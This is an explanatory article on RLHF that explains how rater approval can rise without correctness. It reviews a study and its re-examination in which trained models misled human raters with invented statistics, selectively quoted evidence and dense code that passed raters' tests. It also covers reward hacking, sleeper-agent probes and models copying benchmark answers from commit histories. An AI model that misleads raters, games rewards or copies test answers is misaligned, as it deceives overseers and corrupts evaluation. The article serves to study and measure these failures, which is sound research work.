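# Measuring the gap between rater approval and correctness while an AI model is trained

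## Approval, correctness and the training signal

Developers train many AI models, including chatbots, on human feedback. People called raters compare or rate a model's outputs, and training adjusts the model to produce more of what they liked. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters may be paid contractors or ordinary users who click on the better of two answers.

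RLHF assumes that raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. On hard tasks, a wrong answer may look right, and training that rewards approval will then reward it as if it were correct. The share of outputs that raters approve can therefore rise during training while the share that are correct stays the same. This gap can have several causes, one of which is that the model's wrong answers have become more convincing. Finding out whether that has happened starts with understanding how RLHF works and defining "approval" and "correct" precisely.

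### How RLHF works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the method its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on human choices between pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, guided by a score. It may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which would be too expensive to have people watch in full. So they trained a second model to predict which clip a person would prefer, and used its predictions as the score. People then judged less than 1% of what the program did. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 human judgements, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes the same work. The judgements took less than an hour of one person's time, while the program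 had about 70 hours of simulated practice.

The second model is the reward model, and language models now have one too. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe that others have followed since:

1. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate them.
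2. The contractors ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings.
3. An optimisation algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the reward model's score, on about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels at all.

The third step is where most of the pressure comes from, and no human takes part in it.

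The mathematics of the second step is short. The reward model gives each output a number r, and the standard assumption links the numbers to human choices like this:

P(raters prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded human choices most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A reward score of 4.2 therefore has no meaning on its own and can't be converted into a percentage of right answers.

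Their survey also gives an example in which models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change and suggested checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which was both longer and correct. The recorded choice doesn't include the rater's reason, so it is equally consistent with a preference for correct answers, long answers or careful-sounding ones. A reward model trained on thousands of such choices can learn to reward the wrong feature.

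For this reason, developers usually add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting version. Liu and colleagues write that without this penalty, the model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. The penalty slows this exploitation but does not rule it out.

The training signal is the score that a model is optimised against, whatever its source. The sources have changed since 2022, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes two that are now used alongside human ratings. In one, AI judges (models that do a rater's job) supply the preferences. In the other, the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum has the right answer. Preference data is still used. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement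 learning" among the text that went into the model.

### Three quantities

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rater approval, correctness and the training signal, which people conflate when they say a model is getting "better".

Developers want outputs to be correct, meaning right by the best available standard, whatever any rater thought of them. Establishing correctness typically takes several experts working without a time limit. For some tasks, a known answer or a thorough set of tests can replace the experts, but most chatbot requests have neither. No developer can afford to have experts judge every output in a training run.

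Relying on human judgement is the first way to save effort, and that judgement usually comes from one person working under time pressure. Raters take shortcuts and miss subtle errors. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which raters approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. On public sites where users vote for the better of two chatbots, they may spend about a minute on each judgement.

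The training signal takes even less effort to collect, because a reward model can score an output without anyone reading it. Step three of the recipe depends on that. But the reward model learns from raters, so it picks up their weaknesses, and it adds errors of its own wherever it predicts their ratings badly. Wang and colleagues note that an AI judge likewise passes its blind spots into the signal. Automatic checks don't rely on raters, but they reward only what they check.

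### Four rates on a hundred outputs

Comparing human judgement with correctness requires only counting. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 of them correctly, and raters accept or reject each answer without knowing which are correct.

| | Raters accept | Raters reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Four rates come out of this table.

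- The approval rate is the share of all outputs that raters accept: 55 of 100, or 55%.
- Correctness is the share of all outputs that are right: 50 of 100, or 50%.
- The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept: 15 of 50, or 30%.
- The true positive rate is the share of right outputs that raters accept: 40 of 50, or 80%.

The approval rate follows from the other three:

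approval rate = correctness × true positive rate + (1 − correctness) × false positive rate

In this example, the approval rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. This is close to the correctness rate of 0.5 only because the raters' two kinds of error nearly cancel. Out of 100 answers, they rejected ten correct ones and approved fifteen wrong ones, so a quarter of their verdicts were mistaken.

Now suppose that after more training the approval rate is 65%. A developer who sees only that number cannot tell which of several things has happened. Three simple possibilities give exactly the same figure:

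| What changed | Right outputs | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 40 | 15 | 55% | 80% | 30% |
| The model gives more right answers | 70 | 56 | 9 | 65% | 80% | 30% |
| Raters recognise every right answer | 50 | 50 | 15 | 65% | 100% | 30% |
| Wrong answers convince more often | 50 | 40 | 25 | 65% | 80% | 50% |

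Measuring correctness as well as approval can rule out the first possibility, but it cannot distinguish the last two rows, where approval rises by ten points and correctness stays flat. In one, the model has perhaps learned to explain its right answers more clearly, which is a real gain. In the other, raters now accept half of the wrong answers they see. Only the false positive rate separates these cases, and it has to be read alongside the true positive rate because raters who become more lenient accept more of both correct and incorrect outputs.

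### Two ways for the quantities to come apart

Optimising hard for an imperfect score tends to make it a worse measure of quality. Economists call this Goodhart's law, and Wang and colleagues describe how it works in training. At first, outputs that score well are mostly good. Further optimisation then pushes the model toward kinds of output that were rare when the reward model was trained, where the score tracks surface features that used to accompany quality. What happens next depends on whether those features would also mislead people.

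In ordinary reward hacking, the training signal rises without the task getting done, in ways that a competent rater who looked would reject. The standard example, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) retells from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and therefore closes its cameras. It scores very well, but anyone who walks into the room can see the dirty floor. Language models produce milder versions. Wen and colleagues mention a summariser trained on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary, whose high-scoring summaries were barely readable. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalls the months when several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins and gremlins, which users could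 notice without any expertise. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, which had given higher scores to outputs that mentioned such creatures.

In the other case, rater-misleading, training makes wrong outputs more convincing to people, so raters' judgement gets worse. An early example comes from the 2017 work on video clips, in which raters judged from a camera image how well a robot grasped an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be holding it, and the raters approved. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could estimate depth, without changing the robot's training method.

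The example also shows that the line between the two failures depends on who the raters are and what time and tools they have. With the white lines in place, the same trick would count as ordinary reward hacking, because raters would see through it. Similarly, a program with a hidden bug may mislead a student who has ten minutes but not a specialist who has a day.

Terms vary. Many authors use "reward hacking" for any gain in the score without a gain in the real objective, which covers both cases. Wen and colleagues use "U-Sophistry" for the unintended misleading of raters, and treat it as a form of reward hacking that exploits the human rater as well as the training signal.

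During optimisation the model receives only the training signal, never a rater's verdict. Wen and colleagues therefore consider misleading people harder than raising the score alone, since whatever raises the score must also happen to work on humans. They argue that this can happen because the reward model learns from raters. If raters give too much credit to fluent, rhetorical arguments, a reward model that imitates them will probably do so too. Optimisation then produces more such arguments, which are judged by people with the same weakness. Their 2024 experiment tested this with human raters on questions with known right answers, and it remains the main evidence.

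Weaker evidence points the same way. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, the share of a model's responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. Misleading language also increased on a set of political questions, with weasel words up by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by about 6.1%. An evaluator could notice a vague claim and still like the response, so the result doesn't show that anyone was fooled. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives one researcher's impression, from heavy use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on tasks chosen to be difficult, that AI outputs are getting better at seeming good faster than they are getting better. The researcher checks such outputs closely but gives no rates.

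### Why misled raters are hard to notice

In ordinary reward hacking, the training signal rises while human approval of the outputs stays flat or drops, so a developer can catch it by reading a few dozen examples. When raters are being misled, the signal and the approval rate rise together, just as they do when a model is really improving. Telling these two cases apart requires measuring correctness, which takes more work than measuring the signal or approval.

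Reading a few examples may not help developers find the gap, because they can fall for the same answers as raters, as Wen and colleagues observe. Testing with new raters may not reveal it either. Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models mainly by asking contractors to rate the outputs, and they included contractors who had supplied no training data. These contractors preferred the new models at about the same rate as those who had supplied it. This suggests that the models had not merely adapted to the tastes of one small team, but it does not rule out a mistake that both groups would make.

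Collecting fresh human judgements throughout training is the usual way to stop a model from exploiting flaws in its reward model, but it can also reinforce the exploit. Christiano and colleagues found that it prevented such exploitation in their programs. This works when raters reject the exploit, because their rejections train the reward model to score it lower. If raters accept a misleading output, their judgements train the reward model to score it higher.

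Developers who train on approval therefore face two separate questions. The first is whether their raters are being misled now, meaning that they accept more of the model's wrong outputs than they did before training because of changes in the outputs. The second is whether the model is near a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a given group of raters can no longer tell its right outputs from its wrong ones. A model could reach this threshold by taking on harder problems, even if its wrong answers became no more persuasive in style.

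On the hundred outputs above, raters at the threshold might accept 30 of the 50 right answers and 30 of the 50 wrong ones. Their approval rate would be 60%, five points higher than when they could still tell right answers from wrong ones.

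## The main human experiment and the attempt to repeat it

To find out whether training has misled raters, researchers need people to judge a model's outputs from before and after training, on questions with known answers. Wen and colleagues did this with about 150 hours of human work and presented their results at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025. They trained small models in three ways. Each time, raters accepted far more of the wrong outputs after training than before, although the models had barely improved at the tasks. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-ran part of the training and found faults that probably explain much of the result, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

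### Tasks, models and training signals

One task was reading comprehension, with questions from QuALITY, a dataset of long passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer to each question. QuALITY offers four options per question, but Wen and colleagues kept only the right answer and the wrong one that had attracted the most votes, so a model that guessed would be right half the time. The model had to choose an option and write an argument for it.

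The other task was programming, with problems from the APPS benchmark. Each problem comes with a reference solution and an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

The experiment used two small models with seven billion parameters each, Meta's Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. The researchers first trained each model to imitate examples, 531 for reading and 2,148 for programming, which produced the "before" version. They then optimised that version against a training signal to get the "after" version.

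For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. The task-specific one learned from about 8,500 human judgments of answers presented with arguments, collected in an earlier study of AI debate that gave judges no time limit. The general one learned from about 38,700 choices on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two chatbots. The general model is closer to what commercial developers use.

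For the programming task, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they built a signal that imitated raters. No human judged programs during that training run. In a pilot study, raters had checked each program by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem, meaning the two that the starting model's programs passed most often. This signal had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between one rater and another and 0.49 between true correctness and raters' verdicts.

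### How the raters worked

For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 people on the freelance site Upwork, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. Each person judged ten practice arguments. The researchers then dropped people with very low accuracy, particularly anyone who simply agreed with the model, and kept 35. For the programming task, they hired 20 people who knew Python, mainly students of computer science and electronic engineering, and kept ten. They removed people who seemed to paste in answers from ChatGPT or who wrote careless tests. They also disabled copying in the programming interface to stop people from giving the code to a chatbot.

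Raters judging answers about a passage had three minutes per answer, with the full passage on screen. Raters judging code had ten minutes and could write tests and run the code. None of the raters knew whether an output came from the model before or after training, and no rater saw the same question twice.

Raters judged each output on a five-step scale, from certain that it was wrong to certain that it was right. Wen and colleagues counted only the top two steps as acceptance, so "unsure" counted as a rejection. Readers earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one at full confidence, $4 and $2 at 75% confidence, and $2 for "unsure". To discourage programmers from staying neutral, the researchers set the payments so that a verdict at 75% confidence never earned less than "unsure". They warn against reading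 the stated confidence as a true probability.

The researchers chose 250 questions for each task. On 200, the models before and after training were either both right or both wrong, with a balance between the two. On the other 50, one model was right and the other wrong. The researchers reweighted the verdicts so that approval and error reflected the models' average performance. They calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both models got wrong, which keeps the comparison fair but leaves perhaps 100 questions for each one.

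### What happened to the raters' judgement

In the table, rater error is the share of all verdicts that disagreed with the answer key.

| Set-up | Change in approval rate | Rater error, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
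| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. On the reading task with the task-specific reward model, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random, even though they could see the passage.

The false positive rates are imprecise. Both reading set-ups began from the same model, but its rate was 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other. Each set-up used a different group of wrong answers, because the group depended on what the trained model also got wrong. The increases of 18 to 24 points are still several times larger than that difference.

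Greater leniency alone could also have raised the false positive rate, so the true positive rate matters too. Wen and colleagues do not list it among their measures, but it is possible to estimate how it changed. Approval and error both include the wrong outputs that raters accepted. Subtracting one from the other removes that part. If correctness stays at a fraction c, then:

change in approval − change in error = 2c × change in true positive rate

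Correctness was about 50% on reading and about 35% on programming. With these values, the formula implies that the true positive rate on reading fell by nearly 10 points with the task-specific reward model and rose by about 2 points with the general one, while the rate on programming barely changed. Raters accepted many more wrong outputs without accepting many more correct ones, so they became worse at telling the two apart. These estimates are rough because correctness shifted slightly.

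Raters also became more confident in their mistakes. On the reading task, more of them marked wrong answers as right with full confidence. On the programming task, the increase came mostly at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because programmers know how hard it is to be sure that code has no bugs.

They then checked simpler explanations, including whether a few gullible raters had produced the whole effect. Error went up for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% on programming. Paired t-tests, which compare each rater's error on the two models, gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if training had made no real difference to rater error. The programming result is the weakest because it depends on only ten people. The tests account only for differences between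 raters, so they can't rule out that a second training run from the same starting point would have produced a more or less misleading model.

The raters kept up their effort on the trained model's work. Readers used the full three minutes on both models' answers. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

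### How wrong outputs became more convincing

Wen and colleagues read the raters' written reasons for their judgments. On the reading-comprehension questions, both models invented evidence, but the trained model did so more convincingly. One question asked about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The starting model defended a wrong answer with general reasoning about costs, while the trained model defended the same answer with made-up figures, including a gain to the British economy of $1.7 billion a year. The rater accepted the trained model's answer and cited the statistics as the reason. The trained model also picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer.

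The starting model's errors were often easy to spot. In one case it argued first for option A and then for option B, and the rater noticed. The trained model argued for one option throughout, and its reasoning errors were harder to see.

On programming, the starting model's wrong programs usually failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests and the starting model's passed 58.3%. The rater still found the mistake in the starting model's program, because its checking step was in a separate, readable function. The trained model's program used nested loops that were hard to follow, so the rater relied on tests, and the program passed all of them. On average, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow. The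 researchers measured only this part of the explanation across many outputs, and the rest comes from examples they selected.

The trained model's programs were also free of the mistakes that raters look for first. In one problem, the task is to decide whether a cinema clerk can give everyone in a queue the right change. The starting model's program read the entry two places back in the queue without checking that it existed, and the rater spotted this at once. The trained model's program did not have this error and passed the rater's five tests, but it was still wrong.

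This fits the way the researchers built the programming signal. They rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, and raters judged programs with a few easy tests of their own. The raters' tests differed from those used in training, so the model had learned something more general than two specific answers. But because the signal closely resembled the raters' method, it is less surprising that programs scoring well on it also satisfied the raters.

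### Training on correctness, and a detector that failed

To test whether training had misled raters because the reward signal was flawed, Wen and colleagues ran an oracle-reward control. They rewarded the reading model only for right answers and the programming model only for programs that passed every APPS test. Raters then judged a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved on both tasks. Approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed signals.

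The researchers conclude that their training code worked and that flaws in the signal caused the misleading outputs. The programming control supports this well, since raters became more confident and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The reading control is harder to interpret because nothing in that run rewarded good arguments. The arguments were poor, so raters often chose "unsure", which counted as a rejection. We would expect a low false positive rate from a model that no longer argues well for either right or wrong answers.

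Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. MacDiarmid and colleagues had used a probe on "sleeper agents", models that MacDiarmid and other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. MacDiarmid's team built the probe from the model's activations on two opposite answers to a question about whether the model was a helpful AI. The probe scored 99.3% on AuROC, where random guessing scores 50% and perfect separation 100%.

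Wen and colleagues replaced this probe with a small neural network and tried many settings, but even the best score was little better than guessing on their own model. They argue that misleading behaviour that researchers plant on purpose may differ from behaviour that arises by accident, so a detector that works on one may not work on the other. A simpler possibility is that a probe can detect a sleeper agent switching between its two modes, while a seven-billion-parameter model that writes a wrong program may have no internal sign that the program is wrong.

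### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally planned to extend the experiment by using AI judges in place of human feedback. They began by re-running the reading set-up with the general reward model. At first, as in the original experiment, the training signal rose while correctness fell slightly. They published their later findings on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 and in a version for ICLR's 2026 blog-post track.

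They found that each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions. They then tested the starting model that Wen's team had released, and it answered B 88.5% of the time. A model that based its answers on the story would not do this, so they went through the code.

Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut every story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2's limit of 4,096 tokens made some cutting unavoidable, but far less than this. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to answer the question. It judged that 88.6% of the training stories and 86.4% of the validation stories did not. Its judgement is probably reasonable, since it chose the right answer more than 90% of the time when given the full text.

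The reward models had even less information. Each received the question, the two options, and the trained model's answer and argument, but not the story. It could judge whether a quotation was real or an answer was right only by how the argument sounded. On most questions, the trained model could do no better than guess and then argue for its guess.

Chandna and colleagues are not quite right to say that Wen's team never mentioned this in the paper, since an appendix table lists the reward models' inputs and the story is not among them. But the table also leaves the story out of the trained model's inputs, even though that model received part of it, so a reader would have had no reason to take the table literally.

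They then repeated the training with three changes:

1. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, in a version with eight billion parameters that can take in 128,000 tokens.
2. They gave the full story to both the trained model and the reward model.
3. They asked the trained model to reason before answering rather than after, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. The new instructions also covered a check on quotations, which marked whether each one matched the story word for word.

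In the repeat experiment, correctness rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. The training signal also rose in the repeat, so this time the two moved together.

To find out how much the missing stories mattered, they ran a further test, or ablation, in which they again shortened the stories and withheld them from the reward model but kept the other two changes. Correctness stayed close to chance, which is strong evidence that the missing text had prevented the original model from improving. But reward hacking, which they defined as the signal rising while correctness falls, did not return.

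That second finding conflicts with their summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing information. In the ablation the information was still missing, but the reward hacking was gone. The new model or the new instructions must have contributed to the change, and they did not test those two separately. The check on quotations is one candidate, since it would make invented evidence less useful. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow. It would exclude a case where the signal rises while correctness stays at 50%, even though the model may well be learning to sound right without being right.

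Their figures contain smaller inconsistencies. Correctness rises from 49% to 72% in one passage and from 36% to 70% in another. They say in one place that the programming code cut off about 35% of the problem descriptions, and in another that it cut off roughly 30%. Neither discrepancy changes the direction of a result.

Chandna and colleagues did not re-run the programming experiment, but they found similar faults in its code. The code shortened problem descriptions to 384 tokens, which affected the 30% to 35% just mentioned, and limited each program to the same length. Penalizing programs that run past the limit encourages dense code, which is harder for a rater to follow. This could account for some of the drop in readability. Even so, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the programming effect.

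### The reply from Wen and colleagues

Chandna and colleagues contacted Wen and colleagues before publishing, and the LessWrong post includes the reply. Wen and colleagues describe the experiment as a "model organism", meaning a model built to show a problem so that researchers can study it. Flaws in the reward models were therefore part of the design. They had not trained or instructed the models to deceive anyone, and their reward functions did not directly reward deception. They argue that using a flawed signal is not the same as intending to produce a misleading model, and that the reward models differed enough from real raters for the misleading to count as unintended. They accept that intention comes in degrees and that people may draw the line elsewhere.

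On the shortened stories, they reply that common training software also cuts long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this, even if the largest developers have it. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. Earlier studies of AI debate had also used judges who could not see the whole passage.

The reply about debate is only partly convincing. Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in those studies had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were real and, in some versions, an opponent who argued the other side. The reward models had neither. Time pressure is not a good explanation either, because the people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit. Even a hurried rater can look up one quotation, which a reward model without the story cannot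 do.

The appeal to model organisms also conflicts with the original paper. In it, Wen and colleagues contrasted their work with studies that induce bad behaviour through unusual training, and said that their own result "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". A reader would not have taken that to describe a deliberately flawed set-up.

### How much of the result survives

The re-examination casts the least doubt on the human measurements. Raters did not know which model had written each output, and their verdicts were checked against an answer key. Those who judged reading answers had the full passage, even though the reward model did not. The faults in the training code affect what the model learned to write, but not whether a rater's verdict was right. Raters accepted about two thirds of the trained model's wrong reading answers, and nothing in the re-examination contradicts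 that.

The explanation holds up much less well. On the reading task, the trained model usually could not know the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could improve the model's arguments but hardly its answers. It is fair to say that training on a signal that cannot check evidence made wrong answers more convincing, but the experiment does not show that ordinary RLHF, with complete inputs, would do the same. Chandna and colleagues re-ran only the general reward model, but the task-specific one had the same gaps and there is little reason to expect it to do better. They think the effects Wen and colleagues reported are probably much larger than realistic training would produce. That seems likely for the reading task, although only a study with human raters could measure the difference.

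The rise in reading correctness in the oracle-reward control doesn't fit neatly with the re-examination. If that run used the same shortened stories, the model must have improved without the missing text, perhaps by learning which kinds of option tend to be right. The inputs may then have left more room for improvement than the ablation suggests, at least for a model trained with a signal that could identify right answers.

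The programming result is better supported, because most problem descriptions were complete and the signal at least came from running the code. Its weaknesses are that it relied on only ten raters and that the researchers modelled the signal on the raters' habits.

The re-examination did not test whether corrected training harms raters' judgement, because Chandna and colleagues measured the training signal and correctness but not which answers people accept. Their corrected model still got 28% of questions wrong, and no rater judged those answers. A model can become more accurate and, at the same time, more convincing when it is wrong. If raters had accepted 46.7% of the model's wrong answers before training and 70.2% after, as in the original experiment, the number of answers both wrong and accepted would have fallen from about 24 to about 20 per 100, because fewer answers were wrong. Raters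 would still have become worse at rejecting wrong answers.

Chandna and colleagues could run only one training job at a time, and each took about three days on eight high-end processors. They did not recruit raters, so the only human error rates from the two studies are those of the 35 readers and ten programmers in the original.

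## Choosing tasks with known answers and checking the answer key

Researchers who repeat those measurements on a better-trained model will need tasks with known answers, because they can't calculate a false positive rate without knowing which outputs are wrong. They learn this from the answer key, so mistakes in the key distort the raters' measured error.

### What makes a task usable

The answer key must come from a source other than the raters. If the raters also write the key, a misconception they share will appear in both the key and their ratings, and the error will go undetected. Wen and colleagues avoided this by taking their keys from other people.

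The answer key must also stay out of training. In the programming experiment, the training signal was based on two easy tests. If those tests had also been the answer key, every program that scored well in training would have counted as correct.

Answers can leak into a model before an experiment begins. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over 15 turns. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. Models can also look answers up as they work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company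 that ranks models, dropped a related benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (the records of past changes to the code).

One way to look for leaks is to compare a model's scores on questions whose answers the developer has with its scores on questions whose answers the developer has never had. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, allows this because OpenAI funded it and has only part of the answer key. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 55% of the others. Neither difference is statistically significant, partly because Epoch withheld the solutions to only 53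 main problems and 20 of the hardest, so the comparison could detect only a large leak.

Mistakes in the answer key can also help show whether a model has memorised it. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a paper on working out which meaning a word has in a sentence, proposes correcting the wrong labels and scoring the model again. A model that had memorised the published key would keep giving the old answers, so its accuracy on the corrected items should fall.

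The task also has to be hard enough that raters make mistakes, but not so hard that they have no chance of being right. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, so an ordinary rater could judge only how the solution sounds. If the model solves every task, raters have no wrong outputs to judge. Wen and colleagues found a middle level of difficulty by giving raters less time than the people who made the answer key.

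A test set built from questions that models get wrong can end up with more errors in its answer key, because a model that answers a mislabeled question correctly is marked wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds that image-recognition benchmarks built this way contain a higher proportion of wrong labels.

Lastly, the task should resemble the work the model is being trained to do, since a model may mislead people about long passages without misleading them about arithmetic. However, realistic material tends to be public, and public material leaks into training data. OpenAI recommends privately written tasks and cites its own GDPval, in which specialists write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. This reduces leaks, but it replaces the answer key with human judgement, whose reliability the measurement is supposed to test.

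### Four kinds of answer key

| Key | What settles the answer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match mathematics | A program compares the final answer with a stored one | Bad reasoning that ends in the right answer, and work with no short final answer |
| Hidden test suite | The code passes tests that the model never sees | Bugs that no test covers, and correct code that breaks a test's unstated assumptions |
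| Untimed readers | Several people with plenty of time agree | Mistakes that careful readers share |
| Planted errors | A researcher inserts the mistake | The kinds of mistake that training produces and nobody thought to plant |

Exact matching leaves the least room for dispute about whether an answer is correct. A model answering a FrontierMath problem submits a short program that returns a number or a symbolic expression, and a script compares the result with the solution. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that reviewers checked that a guess has less than a 1% chance of succeeding. Guesses succeed far more often on the two-option reading questions, which makes rater errors harder to measure. If a model guesses correctly but invents evidence for its answer, and a rater notices the invention and rejects the answer, the answer key counts the rejection as an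 error.

Hidden tests run the program, so the result doesn't depend on how the code reads. But they cover only the inputs their writers thought of, and the audits below show that they sometimes pass incorrect programs and fail correct ones.

Keys made by untimed readers cover the questions closest to what people ask chatbots, because those questions are in ordinary language. Agreement between the readers is evidence that they are right, but not proof. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, separate two standards that are confused when an automatic method compares outputs with a short reference answer. Under one, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under the other, it fails only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific claim that is false. A right answer that adds a true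 detail missing from the reference, such as a correct date, fails the first standard but passes the second.

Valjakka and colleagues had one person label 900 answers by the second standard, using outside sources where necessary, and a second person independently label 300 of them. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.808, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic methods agreed with the human labels substantially less, and many of their mistakes were correct answers marked wrong. Telling an AI model to apply the second standard usually improved its agreement with people. A researcher using reference answers should therefore write down which standard the answer key applies and give raters the same one.

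Planting an error in an output ensures that the altered version is wrong, but it doesn't show that the original was right, so the originals still need another answer key. Planted errors may also differ from the ones that training produces, which is how Wen and colleagues explained the failure of their probe. For the same reason, raters could catch a bug that a researcher inserted and miss one that survived training because it looked harmless.

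### Checking a key in both directions

An answer key can pass bad answers, and it can fail good ones by requiring something the task never mentioned. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested for both faults in the keys for four small Python tasks. The keys were for an experiment in which a search repeatedly kept the programs that scored highest with an AI judge and some visible tests. Held-out tests, which the search could not use, determined whether those programs were correct.

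To find out whether the held-out tests caught bad code, Gozel wrote 16 broken programs. Some returned precomputed answers, some suppressed error messages and some mishandled boundary cases. The reference solutions passed the held-out tests, and 15 of the broken programs failed. The one that passed rearranged the user's original list while sorting it. One held-out test was meant to catch this, but its example list was already in order, so sorting it changed nothing. Gozel also found a task whose error handling was covered only by the visible tests, and added the missing checks to the held-out tests.

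To find out whether the tests required too much, Gozel looked for a sentence in the task description that supported each one. Two tests had no such sentence. One was the test about rearranging the list, and the other required a particular error for certain invalid inputs. Gozel noticed this only after the experiment had finished, and then rescored all 1,642 stored programs without those two tests. The same programs still counted as overrated by the evaluator, but the average measured correctness of one group of flawed programs fell from 0.68 to 0.52, because every program had passed the list test and received credit for it.

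Gozel also gives a way to tell whether a held-out check adds anything. A check is reachable if some known wrong solution passes every visible test but fails the check. In a task to merge overlapping or touching intervals, a visible test checked that (1, 2) and (2, 3) become (1, 3). A faulty program that also joined (1, 2) to (3, 4), which do not touch, passed every visible test but failed a held-out check on random intervals, so that check is reachable. Of the 13 held-out checks, 12 were reachable, and the exception was the list test whose example was already in order.

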